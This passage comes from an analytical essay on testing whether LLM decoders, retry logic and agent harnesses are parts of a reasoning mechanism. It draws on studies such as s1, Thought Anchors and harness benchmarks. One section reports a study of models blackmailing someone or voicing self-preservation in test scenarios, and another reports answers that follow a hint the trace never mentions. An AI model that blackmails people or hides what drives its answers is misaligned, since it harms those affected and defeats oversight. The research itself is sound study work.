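The excitatory condition, CR1e, requires the experimenter to produce the candidate's activity directly. The simplest way to try this with a decoder is to write a token into the trace. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues did so in *s1* (2025), using a model of 32 billion parameters that they had trained on 1,000 worked problems. When the model was about to produce the marker that ends its reasoning, their software blocked the marker and wrote "Wait" instead. In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry". After the "Wait", it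 reread the question, counted again and got three.

This procedure, called budget forcing, raised the score on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 from 50.0% to 56.7%, or two more problems. The software always chose the most probable token, so random sampling doesn't explain the gain, but two problems is a small difference. A further experiment separates the effect of the added word from the effect of continuing to reason. In each case the software blocked the end marker twice.

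| What the software wrote | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked or added | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| End blocked, no word added | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

When the trace was extended with no word added, the model solved 14 fewer of the 500 problems in MATH500. When "Hmm" or "Wait" was added, its total did not fall. The forced word therefore seems to have an effect beyond extending the trace. On AIME, "Wait" did better than the other words by only one problem.

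The gains level off when the software blocks the end marker six times, and blocking it too often can send the model into loops. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that repeated "Wait"s can make an answer switch back and forth between right and wrong. The model's score rose with the fourth "Wait" and fell with the fifth. This is evidence against budget forcing as a way to improve answers, but not against the decoder being part of the reasoning mechanism, because a choice that turns a right answer into a wrong one has still influenced the answer.

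Matching is a bigger problem. Muennighoff and colleagues' greedy decoder had chosen to end the reasoning, so it could not have chosen "Wait" at that point. Writing the word in also bypasses the decoder, because the experimenter produces the result of a choice without the decoder making one.

### Making the decoder choose differently

Changing the random number is a better way to drive a decoder that draws at random. In the example with three tokens, changing this number from 0.4 to 0.6 at T = 1 makes the decoder itself choose B instead of A, while the prompt, the weights, the settings and the network's probabilities stay the same. The random number can affect the answer only through the chosen token, and it has no other connection with the problem. The seed is therefore a good tool for testing the decoder, although it is not itself a component.

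Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) in effect demonstrate this on a large scale in *Thought Anchors*. They had DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model, try 1,000 maths problems ten times each, and selected ten difficult ones that it solved in 25–75% of attempts. The attempts at each problem differed in their random draws, and these were enough to determine whether the model answered correctly.

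They then looked for the sentences that mattered. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect trace, which averaged 144 sentences. At each sentence S, they let the model finish the trace 100 times with S in place, and 100 times from just before S, so that it wrote a new sentence T. They kept the runs in which T differed in meaning from S and compared the answers A′ in those runs with the answers A in the runs that contained S:

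importance of S = D_KL[ p(A′ | T differs from S) ‖ p(A) ]

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero if they are the same.

One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Five digits of four bits each would make 20, but the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits, so the answer is 19. In the trace examined, the model's chance of reaching 19 declined from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13 the model set out to convert the number to decimal, and its chance of success rose sharply. Across all 20 traces, sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt mattered more than sentences that carried out calculations, probably because a plan determines most of the calculation that follows.

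Bogdan and colleagues were studying reasoning traces and did not apply MIE, but their comparison fits MIE's bottom-up conditions well. The runs without sentence 13 inhibit a particular series of choices, and the runs with it produce those choices. The comparison also satisfies Matching better than forcing a word would, because the decoder drew both the original sentence and the replacements from the network's probabilities.

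*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters in scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. The researchers inserted sentences that might change its decision, for example by expressing doubt. Some sentences were off-policy, meaning the model would not plausibly have written them at that point. The researchers wrote these by hand or took them from another model or another trace. To get on-policy sentences, they had the model write many continuations and kept the ones with the intended meaning.

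Off-policy sentences changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing very little, while on-policy sentences changed them far more and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. The difference was smaller in the text just after the insertion. In the blackmail scenario, 11% of on-policy sentences and 25–28% of off-policy ones had no visible effect on that text, but both kinds led to a change of plan about equally often. Macar and colleagues suggest that unnatural insertions trigger error correction, so that the model ignores or soon overrides them.

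This gives Matching a fairly precise meaning for decoders. A token is within the normal range if the decoder, with its actual settings, could have chosen it at that point, and the cut-off makes this easy to check. An experimenter who forces a token from outside that range is testing a different activity, and the result may underestimate or overestimate the decoder's influence. Under greedy choice, only one token is in range at each point, so the experimenter would have to change the prompt to get a different one.

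Traces also contain backups, since the model may write an idea again a few sentences after an experimenter removes it. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until an idea stayed out of the trace, and counted the attempts. Statements expressing a wish for self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the decision, with a divergence of about 0.001–0.003. Removing sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had more effect. However, runs in which an idea never returns may differ from the others in other ways too.

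A sentence can thus appear in a trace and pass CR2* without contributing noticeably to the decision, and the same must be true of the choices that produced it. The evidence supports the claim that some of a decoder's choices lie between the prompt and the answer, and these are enough to make choosing part of the mechanism in the runs where they occur.

### Two routes from one step to the next

A defender of the view that only the network reasons could reply that most of the reasoning never goes through the decoder. In most systems, the software stores many of the values that the network computes at each position in the text, so that later passes can read them instead of computing them again. After the pass that ends in "multiply together the", the next pass therefore depends on that pass in two ways:

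- network → probabilities → chosen token → next pass
- network → stored values → next pass

The second route bypasses the decoder and can carry a lot of information. A choice among 131,072 tokens conveys at most 17 bits, whereas the stored values for a single position can include many thousands of numbers. The planned rhyme that Lindsey and colleagues found probably depended on this route, since the network represented "rabbit" before the decoder had chosen any word of the second line.

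But the text and the weights determine the stored values. If the software discarded the stored values after every token and sent the whole text through the network again, the network would compute the same values, apart from rounding. Only the chosen token would then carry information from one pass to the next. So the number of routes between passes depends on how engineers built the system, but one of them runs through the token in either case.

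To find out what each route carries, an experimenter can hold one fixed while changing the other. Suppose the agent works on two problems, one about the numbers from 1 to 10 and the other about the numbers from 1 to 12. In both runs it has written the same words so far, ending in "multiply together the". The experimenter saves both sets of stored values and continues from each of them twice, once with "primes" and once with "highest", which leads to "highest power of each prime". If the token determines the method and the stored values carry the range of numbers, the answers should be:

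| Chosen token | Stored values from the 1–10 problem | Stored values from the 1–12 problem |
|---|---|---|
| "primes" | 210 | 2,310 |
| "highest" | 2,520 | 27,720 |

The two rows within a column have different tokens but the same stored values. If their answers differ, that is evidence that the decoder's choice lies on the path to the answer. The columns within a row have the same token but different stored values, so a difference between their answers shows an influence that bypassed the decoder's choice.

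Swapping all the stored values effectively changes the problem, because they include the values for the prompt. A stricter test swaps only the values for the trace. If the answer still changes, something the network computed during its reasoning has reached the answer without passing through the decoder. However, mixing values from two runs may produce an unnatural combination, a risk that activation patching shares.

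Resampling already provides the comparison between rows. When Bogdan and colleagues continued a trace from just before sentence 13, the runs shared the same stored values for everything earlier and differed only in the new tokens. They also blocked all later tokens from attending to a chosen sentence, without changing the text. Blocking attention doesn't separate the two routes, because after the next pass a token can influence the network only through the values stored at its own position. Blocking access to those values hides both the token and whatever else the network computed there.

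A different experiment by Macar and colleagues comes closer to comparing columns. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was B. For each of 40 questions on which the hint worked, they selected a trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the first part of the trace into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish it 100 times. The copied tokens stayed the same, but the network computed new stored values for them without the hint.

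The model gave the hinted answer more often as more of the trace was copied. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for it. Since the new prompt contained no hint, the hint could affect the answer only through the tokens the decoder had chosen in the earlier run. To estimate how much of the hint's effect also passes through the stored values, a researcher could finish the same partial traces with the hint left in the prompt and compare the results.

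## Testing retry logic, with a worked example

For testing retry logic, the process starts when the user submits a problem and ends when they receive an answer, so it can include several attempts. It is easiest to start with an invented agent, because we can calculate every result. Its numbers illustrate the method and don't describe any existing system.

### An agent with two retries

The agent's network has a 0.6 probability of solving an ordinary problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. A checker accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one. After a rejection, the retry logic discards the answer and starts a new attempt from the same prompt, at most twice. If the third attempt also fails, the user receives its wrong answer.

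All three attempts fail with probability 0.4³ = 0.064, so the user gets a right answer in 93.6% of runs. On harder problems, the network succeeds with probability 0.3 per attempt, and the agent succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657.

| | Ordinary problems | Harder problems |
|---|---|---|
| Success without retries | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Success with up to two retries | 0.936 | 0.657 |
| Runs with no retry | 60% | 30% |
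| Runs with one retry | 24% | 21% |
| Runs with two retries | 16% | 49% |

The activity to test is starting another attempt after a rejection. CR1i requires inhibiting this activity, so the experimenter sets the number of allowed retries to zero. Success on ordinary problems falls from 0.936 to 0.6, although the network, prompt and checker are unchanged. The intervention is mild because most runs contain no retry anyway, and even with retries allowed, 6.4% of runs use up their attempts and end with a wrong answer.

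For CR2*, the experimenter submits a problem and records what the retry logic does before the answer arrives. Retries occur in 40% of runs on ordinary problems and 70% of runs on harder ones, so the retry rate depends on the input. CR2* also counts only runs in which the process reaches its output. If the output is a right answer, retries occur in 36% of the successful runs on ordinary problems and 54% of the successful runs on harder ones.

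For CR1e, changing the checker's report from "pass" to "fail" is better than calling the network by hand, because the retry logic then starts the attempt itself. Calling the network by hand would bypass the retry logic, much as writing "Wait" into a trace bypasses the decoder.

Suppose the checker wrongly accepts an incorrect first answer, as the divisibility check would accept 3,628,800. Without interference, the user receives that answer and the chance of success is 0. If the experimenter changes the report to a rejection, and the checker works properly from then on, two attempts remain and the chance of success rises to 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. This meets CR1e. It also satisfies Matching, because the retry logic starts a new attempt after a wrong answer in ordinary runs too, and only the trigger is artificial.

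If the first answer is right, forcing a retry discards it and lowers the chance of success from 1 to 0.84. The experiment confirms that a retry can affect the answer, but it does not meet CR1e, which requires the activity to bring about the output. It also violates Matching, because this agent never retries after a right answer.

With a less reliable checker, retrying after a right answer could be normal. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examined how automatic checkers judged eight attempts by a small Qwen model at each problem. The checkers' errors were so similar within a problem that the eight attempts gave about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. The errors clustered most in answers that are hard to parse, such as fractions and square roots. A checker like that might reject the same right answer several times in a row.

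The timing of retries is also part of the activity. If the software always retried twice, whatever the checker reported, and gave the user the last answer, success would be 0.6, the same as with no retries. The gain to 0.936 depends on keeping right answers and replacing wrong ones, so the retry logic and the checker produce it together.

### A log writer and a time limit

A test is useless if every part of the program passes it, so it helps to run the test on two parts that should give different results.

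The agent's log writer adds a line to a file after each attempt. It writes 1.56 lines per run on ordinary problems and 2.19 on harder ones, so it passes CR2*. But switching it off leaves the success rate at 0.936, and making it write extra lines has no effect either. The log writer therefore resembles the changes in blood flow that accompany a mental task. The experimenter still has to check whether a backup took over when the log writer was off, and in software, reading the code can settle this. If no other part of the program reads the file, the log cannot influence the answer.

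The result would be different if the loop copied the log into the next prompt, as the agent looking for the smallest common multiple copied its line about the failure.

Now suppose the agent also has a time limit of 60 seconds per problem, and each attempt takes 25 seconds. Only two attempts fit, so success on ordinary problems drops to 0.84. Removing the limit restores 0.936, and shortening it to 30 seconds lowers success to 0.6. The limit affects the result, but it is 60 seconds for every problem, so it fails CR2*. How often the software cuts a run short, however, does vary with difficulty, from 16% of runs on ordinary problems to 49% on harder ones.

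| Candidate | CR1i (inhibit) | CR1e (drive) | CR2* (record) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry logic | Met: 0.936 falls to 0.6 | Met: 0 rises to 0.84 | Met: acts in 40% or 70% of runs |
| Log writer | Not met: success stays at 0.936 | Not met | Met: 1.56 or 2.19 lines per run |
| Time limit of 60 seconds | Changes the output: 0.84 rises to 0.936 without it | A fixed setting has no activity to stimulate | Not met: the same for every problem |

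The time limit is a standing condition, like the decoder's settings, and its status is open for the same reason.

### Runs in which no retry fires

In 60% of runs on ordinary problems, the first answer is right and the retry logic never starts another attempt. If an experimenter repeats such a run with the same random numbers but deletes the retry code, the user receives the same answer. It is hard to see what the code contributed to that answer, though it is still part of the agent, just as a spare wheel is part of a car even on trips without a puncture.

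Reading the checker's report and letting a right answer through is a different activity, which would need its own test. One could object that the retry logic does this in every run, and so acts in every run. But if the loop passes an answer to the user whenever nothing stops it, a right answer still gets through after the retry code is deleted.

On the account that Craver and colleagues developed for particular events, the retry logic is a component in the runs where a retry leads to the answer and idle in the others. It is also a component in the 6.4% of runs where all three attempts fail, because the user receives the third answer as a result of two retries, and a step can lead to a result without improving it.

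A general claim that retry logic is a component of the agent's mechanism is more useful if it states how often the retry logic acts and on which problems, for example that it leads to the answer in 40% of runs on ordinary problems. Without those details, the claim could mean that the retry logic contributes in every run, which is false, or that it has contributed at least once, which is true but uninformative.

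Even the rate of retries doesn't measure how much they matter. If q is the chance that an attempt fails, allowing up to two retries raises the chance of success by q − q³. The gain is largest, at 0.385, when q is about 0.58. It is zero if the network never fails or always fails, although in the second case the retry logic fires twice in every run.

Craver and colleagues suggest extending their account to kinds of mechanism by using an idea from the philosopher J. L. Mackie. He argued that a cause is often an INUS condition, which is an insufficient but necessary part of a set of conditions that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the effect. For the invented agent, one sufficient set is that the first attempt fails, the retry logic starts a second, and the second succeeds. The retry logic is a necessary part of that set, but the set is not necessary for a right answer, because the first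 attempt might have succeeded. By this standard, the retry logic is relevant to how the agent solves problems in general, even though it is idle in most runs. The log writer is not a necessary part of any such set, because the other conditions produce the answer without it. Craver and colleagues do not work out the proposal, and they say it still needs to be combined with their account of particular cases.

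### When the same problems keep failing

The 0.936 figure assumes that every ordinary problem has the same chance of success, though some problems are much harder than others for a given network. Suppose instead that the network has a 0.9 chance of solving each problem in one half of the set and a 0.3 chance of solving each problem in the other half. A single attempt still succeeds 60% of the time, and the code still retries in 40% of runs, but most retries are now on problems the network is likely to fail again.

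| How the problems differ | Success with one attempt | Runs with a retry | Success with up to two retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All have a chance of 0.6 | 0.6 | 40% | 0.936 |
| Half have 0.9, half have 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% | 0.828 |
| 60% always succeed, 40% never do | 0.6 | 40% | 0.6 |

The code is identical in all three rows, but in the last row the retry logic behaves like the log writer. It responds to the problem without affecting whether the answer is right, so it passes CR2* and fails CR1i.

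*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives the general formula for success within k attempts when problem i has its own chance of success pᵢ:

success within k attempts = 1 − average of (1 − pᵢ)^k

The calculation has to raise each problem's chance of failure to the power k and then average the results across problems. Averaging first treats all the problems as equally hard and overstates what retries achieve. Attempts at the same problem can still be independent. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) also assumes this independence and corrects its predictions for the differences between questions.

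Results from recent models lie between the extremes. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5.5 eight times on each of its auditing tasks. A single attempt succeeded with probability 0.69. If all tasks were equally hard, the probability of at least one success in three attempts would be 0.97, but it was 0.82, and only 0.87 with eight attempts. The model passed all eight attempts on 44% of tasks, compared with about 5% if tasks were equally hard. *Bank-World* (2026), which tests agents on banking work, found a similar split among 25 tasks, with Opus passing all eight attempts on six tasks and failing all eight on another eight tasks. Both benchmarks simply repeated each task, so they measure the most that an agent with a perfect checker could gain from retrying.

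An older model's results come close to the last row of the table. In *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026), GPT-4o solved 43.38% of programming tasks with one attempt and 44.51% with three. Retry logic would have run on more than half of the tasks, but it would have turned failure into success on only about one in a hundred of all tasks.

The same network can be near either extreme, depending on the task. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gave a small reasoning model arithmetic problems in base 7. On three-digit addition, its success rate rose from 0.08 with one attempt to 0.98 with 32, roughly what we would expect if the problems were all equally hard. On multiplication with seven or more digits, all 32 attempts failed on every problem. Any conclusion about retry logic therefore depends on the problems as well as the agent.

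When retries help, they can make up for a weaker network. *Blind Spots* (2026) tested models on tasks in a computer terminal. With 32 attempts, a model of 9 billion parameters solved 84.0% of one set of tasks, while the much stronger GLM-5.2 solved 72.8% with one attempt. GLM-5.2 was still ahead when both models had 32 attempts.

A retry rule can also be designed to make the next attempt less like the last. A retry with a greedy decoder and an unchanged prompt will repeat the first attempt, apart from small rounding effects. *ContraPrompt* (2026), which uses up to three attempts with feedback, sets the temperature to 1.0 because retries at lower temperatures tend to reproduce the failed reasoning.

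Switching formal languages between attempts also helps. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) compared pairs of wrong attempts to turn programming tasks into formal specifications. On one set of tasks, 10.07% of the pairs were wrong in the same way, compared with 5.72% of pairs whose attempts used different formal languages. Switching models may help more. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates. The correlation between the errors of two attempts was 0.906 when one model made both and 0.591 when different models made them.

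### Studies of agents that retry

In *Are Retrials All You Need?*, Potamitis and Arora (2025) tested a rule very similar to the invented agent's. Whenever an answer was wrong, their software started another attempt without commenting on the mistake, until the answer was right or the budget ran out. They used GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B. In the Game of 24, a puzzle that asks for an expression equal to 24 made from four given numbers, a prompt that just asked for step-by-step reasoning reached 94% success. Success with this prompt rose with temperature, and GPT-4o-mini solved all the puzzles at a temperature of 1.0, using half of the budget.

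A program can easily check whether an expression equals 24. Potamitis and Arora also used HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require facts from several documents. For these questions, the software needed the answer key to know when to retry. An agent in actual use has no answer key, which Potamitis and Arora name as the main limitation of their method. In terms of the invented agent, the retry logic on HotpotQA depended on a checker that only an experimenter could supply.

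*VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an agent gains from retrying when nothing carries over from the failed attempt. An agent based on GPT-4o-mini answered 36 of 100 HotpotQA questions at the first attempt and 50 within five attempts. If the questions had all been equally hard for the agent, it would have answered about 89 within five attempts. On AlfWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, it failed 58 of 134 at first and recovered 24 of them within five more attempts. Newer models also failed most of the tasks they retried on WebShop, where an agent has to find and buy a particular product. Five more attempts recovered 15.3% of the tasks that GPT-5.4 nano had failed and 9.8% of those that DeepSeek-V4-Flash had failed.

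The retry logic ran but left the user no better off when the agent exactly repeated the actions of a failed attempt. The agent failed in all 304 such cases on AlfWorld and all 157 on HotpotQA. When it did something different, it succeeded in 137 of 704 cases on AlfWorld and 59 of 989 on HotpotQA.

Retry code often both starts a new attempt and tells the network what went wrong, and the experiments also separate these two functions. Bai and colleagues compared plain retrying with Reflexion, in which the model writes a comment on its failure and the software adds the comment to the next prompt. Both conditions shared the same first attempt, so any difference arose in later attempts. On WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano's success rate within six attempts was 55% with the comments and 39% without them. For GLM-4.7-FlashX, it was 46% with the comments and 50% without them, a difference that could be due to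 chance.

In a further experiment, the model still wrote comments, but the software withheld them from some attempts. This inhibits the message without changing the rest of the retry logic. On AlfWorld, the agent solved 102 tasks when it always saw the comments and 100 when it never did. But the outcome differed on 28 tasks, since the agent solved 15 only with the comments and 13 only without them. Some of these differences must come from new random draws, so to learn what the comments did in a particular run, a tester would also have to fix the random numbers.

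Retry logic can also work without judging whether an answer is right. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1-mini solve the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs. The solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The software called the model separately for each move, discarded any response longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asked again. It collected responses until one move had three more votes than any other.

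If a network with a chance p of the right move always makes the same mistake when it is wrong, the vote picks the right move with a probability of:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)³)

A network that is wrong once in 1,000 moves would make about 1,000 errors over the whole puzzle if it gave a single response per move. With the vote, the chance of even one error in the whole puzzle is about 1 in 1,000. This calculation again assumes every move is equally hard.

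The agent completed the puzzle without an error, but some moves were much harder than others. In an earlier check on 10,000 sampled moves, the model got no move wrong in both of two runs. Over the full million moves, the first two responses were both wrong more often than they would have been if every move were equally hard. One move took 18 rounds of voting. In the two wrong responses to that move that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one.

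To see what discarding contributed, they took the first two responses to every move and compared their strict rule with a program that tried to repair badly formatted answers. The strict rule hardly changed the overall error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which both responses were wrong. This is good evidence that discarding affects the votes. It doesn't show that the agent would have failed without discarding, because the voting might have corrected the extra errors. To find out, an experimenter would have to rerun the whole puzzle with the repair program and the same voting rule.

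## Testing the orchestration loop

Suppose an agent must find which of a company's 300 invoices are unpaid. It can open files and run short programs, and it needs about 40 rounds of the orchestration loop, with one call to the network in each. The process to explain starts with the user's request and ends when the user receives the list.

We would learn as little from removing the whole loop as from removing the whole decoder. But the loop does several things, and an experimenter can change them separately.

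### Five activities

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, describe one round with three formulas. The state sₜ contains the history, files, plan and remaining budget at round t:

cₜ = C(sₜ)

aₜ ~ π(· | cₜ)

(oₜ, sₜ₊₁) ~ U(sₜ, aₜ)

The harness includes three procedures, C, U and T. C builds the context cₜ that the network receives. The model's response aₜ is a draw from the distribution π. U carries out the action, collects the observation oₜ and updates the state. T ends the run when the state meets its stopping rule.

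Dividing this work into five activities makes it easier to test. The experiments below apply the conditions of matched interlevel experiments (MIE) to the invoice agent.

| Activity | Inhibit it (CR1i) | Drive it (CR1e) | Record it (CR2*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the input | Leave out a file list that the loop would include | Include a file list that the loop would leave out | Which items the loop includes for different requests |
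| Keeping or dropping earlier text | Drop a note about a refund that the loop would keep | Keep a note that the loop would drop | Which notes remain late in the run |
| Running tools | Report one file as unavailable instead of opening it | Run a valid call that the loop would reject | Which calls the loop runs |
| Choosing the next call | Skip a checking step that the loop would start | Start a checking step that the loop would skip | The order of steps for different requests |
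| Stopping | Continue past the point where the loop would end the run | End the run when the list is right but the loop would go on | The round in which the loop stops |

For CR1e, each driving experiment should start from a run that would otherwise fail. To satisfy Matching, the changes also have to resemble what the loop normally does. Dropping the user's request would ruin any run, but a working loop never drops it, so we would learn nothing about how the loop treats old text.

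Some entries will not apply to every agent. If the loop puts the same instructions into every input, those instructions fail CR2* and are a standing condition, like the decoder's temperature. In some agents, the network may also determine the next call more than the loop does. According to *Pairing Matters* (2026), which tests coding models in several harnesses, the network selects each action in OpenCode, OpenHands, mini-SWE-agent and SWE-agent, and the harness executes it. In other harnesses, the code determines the order of the phases, and in some it also determines when the run ends. In these harnesses, the loop's choice of the next call is a much stronger candidate for being part of the mechanism.

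### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs AI benchmarks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in two harnesses. The benchmark consists of turn-based games without instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules and goal by playing. Scores compare the number of actions an agent needs with the number people need.

The Standard harness is the same for all companies' models. It lets the model carry notes forward, and the model chooses what to write in them. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context management. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which summarises a conversation that has grown too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at six levels of reasoning effort:

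| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline comparison of 62.7% with 99.9% uses the best score from each column, and those scores come from different effort levels. At equal effort, the gap is 35.9 points at the maximum level and 45.1 points at the high level. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so small differences within a column mean little, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 35 points at every level.

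Effort made a large difference in the Standard harness and almost none in the other, perhaps because Astra used the extra reasoning to reconstruct what the Standard harness had discarded. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes something similar with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each turn. It also discarded the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and compacted old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this result, but ARC Prize later found an effect in the same direction with Astra.

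Both experiments are good evidence for one activity, keeping or dropping earlier text, because that is the main difference between the harnesses. If an agent normally retains its reasoning, deleting it is inhibition and tests CR1i, whereas if the agent normally deletes its reasoning, retaining it is stimulation and tests CR1e.

We can't tell from these figures how much each of the two settings contributed. OpenAI reports only their joint effect. It also changed the context limit from 175,000 characters to 175,000 tokens, although it says the two limits are close for these games. A tester would need two more runs, one with retained reasoning alone and one with compaction alone.

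Matching is also uncertain because OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so part of the loss in performance may come from putting the network in an unfamiliar situation. A milder test would delete the reasoning from a single earlier turn, or replace it with reasoning from another run of the same game. If the next moves changed to fit the replacement, we would know that the content of the retained text influences play.

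### Crossing models with harnesses

Most other evidence comes from studies that run several models in several harnesses. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks. On Online Mind2Web, a set of web tasks, Claude models did better in the BrowserUse harness, and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct. Harnesses built for a particular benchmark usually beat a general-purpose one, winning 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing scientific papers and 11 of 12 on fixing software.

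*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office and programming tasks, once per combination. Nine of the models scored 5.0 to 9.5 points higher in their best harness than in their worst. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. No harness was best for all ten models.

The same harness can help one model and harm another. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), which uses questions that require research and tools, one harness multiplied the baseline model's odds of success by about 3.6 compared with a simpler reference condition or rival harness. The same change cut the odds by more than half for Haiku, a small Anthropic model. A second analysis of a different selection of the data found that the harness had almost no effect on the baseline model, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

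Studies disagree about whether the model or the harness matters more. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compares eight models and four harnesses across many benchmarks and finds that the range of differences between models is 5.2 times as wide as the range between harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) finds that the harness matters more on a subset of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. Changing the model within one harness moved the score by only 2.5 to 5.0 points, and changing the harness reversed which of two models scored higher in six of nine comparisons.

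Wang and colleagues' study is better controlled than most. They ran five open models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each, with the same servers and time limits throughout. Averaged over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variation in scores, the harness for 12%, and the fit between model and harness for another 12%. The remaining 18% came from differences between repeated runs. On questions about long patient histories, the harness and its fit with the model together accounted for 40%.

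Such percentages reflect only differences between the harnesses tested, and they depend on which models and harnesses the researchers chose. They don't measure how much the loop contributes to the agent's work. If all five harnesses ran tools equally well, running tools would account for none of the variation, even though no agent could complete a browser task without it.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how well the ranking of models in one harness predicts their ranking in another. Their estimates ranged from 0.151 to 0.852 across benchmarks, where 1 means perfect agreement. They used a later version of the leaderboard by Kapoor and colleagues, which has only two or three harnesses per benchmark and leaves out many combinations of models and harnesses. For USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, it covers 14 of the 26 possible combinations.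 Hardy and colleagues calculate that adding tasks without adding harnesses would hardly make the model rankings more reliable.

### Why swapping a whole harness is weak evidence

These comparisons hold the network fixed, so they show that something outside it affects the result, but they rarely show what. In Wang and colleagues' main comparison, each harness came with its own prompts, tool formats, retry rules, stopping rules, output limits and sampling settings, so even the decoder may have changed along with the loop.

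If two harnesses differ in all five of the loop's activities, their versions can be combined into 2⁵ = 32 possible loops, and swapping one harness for the other compares only two of them. A large difference in results could come from any one activity or from a combination. Finding no difference is just as hard to interpret, because one harness may keep old text better while the other stops at a better time, and these effects could cancel out.

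Wang and colleagues' records of the runs show that the total score can be misleading. On medical calculations and questions about patient histories, the harnesses usually differed more in how often the agent answered than in how good its answers were. Answer rates differed by up to 0.54 between harnesses, but on questions that the agent had answered in every harness, the scores differed by only 0.02–0.06 in eight of ten comparisons. With one of the Qwen models, a harness called ZeroClaw ran out of time in 50 of 96 calculation runs. Someone who saw only ZeroClaw's low score might have concluded that it made the agent worse at choosing or using medical formulas.

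A harness can also contain part of the solution. The Decoder, a news site, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known ARC-AGI-3 game with a hand-built harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The harness presumably contained its builders' knowledge of the first game, so the high score isn't evidence that the loop's general design helps an agent play.

### Removing one activity at a time

Wang and colleagues built a simple harness called MH-Lab and switched off one function at a time to separate the mechanisms. The context management function has the model summarise older history when the input becomes too long. The planning function gives the model a tool for updating a plan and displays the plan every round. The tool exposure function lists the available tools directly, and without it the model has to search for a tool and then call it through a separate command.

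The tests used two models, with the same stopping rules and budgets throughout. The first row below gives the complete harness's score on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other rows give the change in score after each removal.

| | Qwen3.6-35B, browser tasks | Qwen3.6-35B, patient histories | GPT-OSS-120B, browser tasks | GPT-OSS-120B, patient histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete harness | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
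| Without context management | −0.39 | −0.12 | −0.17 | +0.06 |
| Without planning | 0.00 | −0.04 | −0.18 | −0.01 |
| Without direct tool exposure | 0.00 | −0.14 | −0.15 | −0.06 |

The browser tasks include resolving a refused insurance claim across several websites. Without summaries, the history exceeded the input limit in 67 of Qwen's 72 runs. This meets CR1i, but the intervention is drastic, since most runs broke down before the agent could finish. It shows that the loop has to keep the input within the limit. To test whether the summaries' content matters, an experimenter would have to keep the summaries and remove or alter one fact in them.

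Wang and colleagues had also set the limit low, at 65,536 tokens, so that the summaries would be needed. With the models' normal limits, the commercial and open-source harnesses in the main comparison summarised in only 2–5% of runs. Like a retry rule, context management does nothing in a run that never needs it. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) makes the size of the context window part of the experiment for a similar reason.

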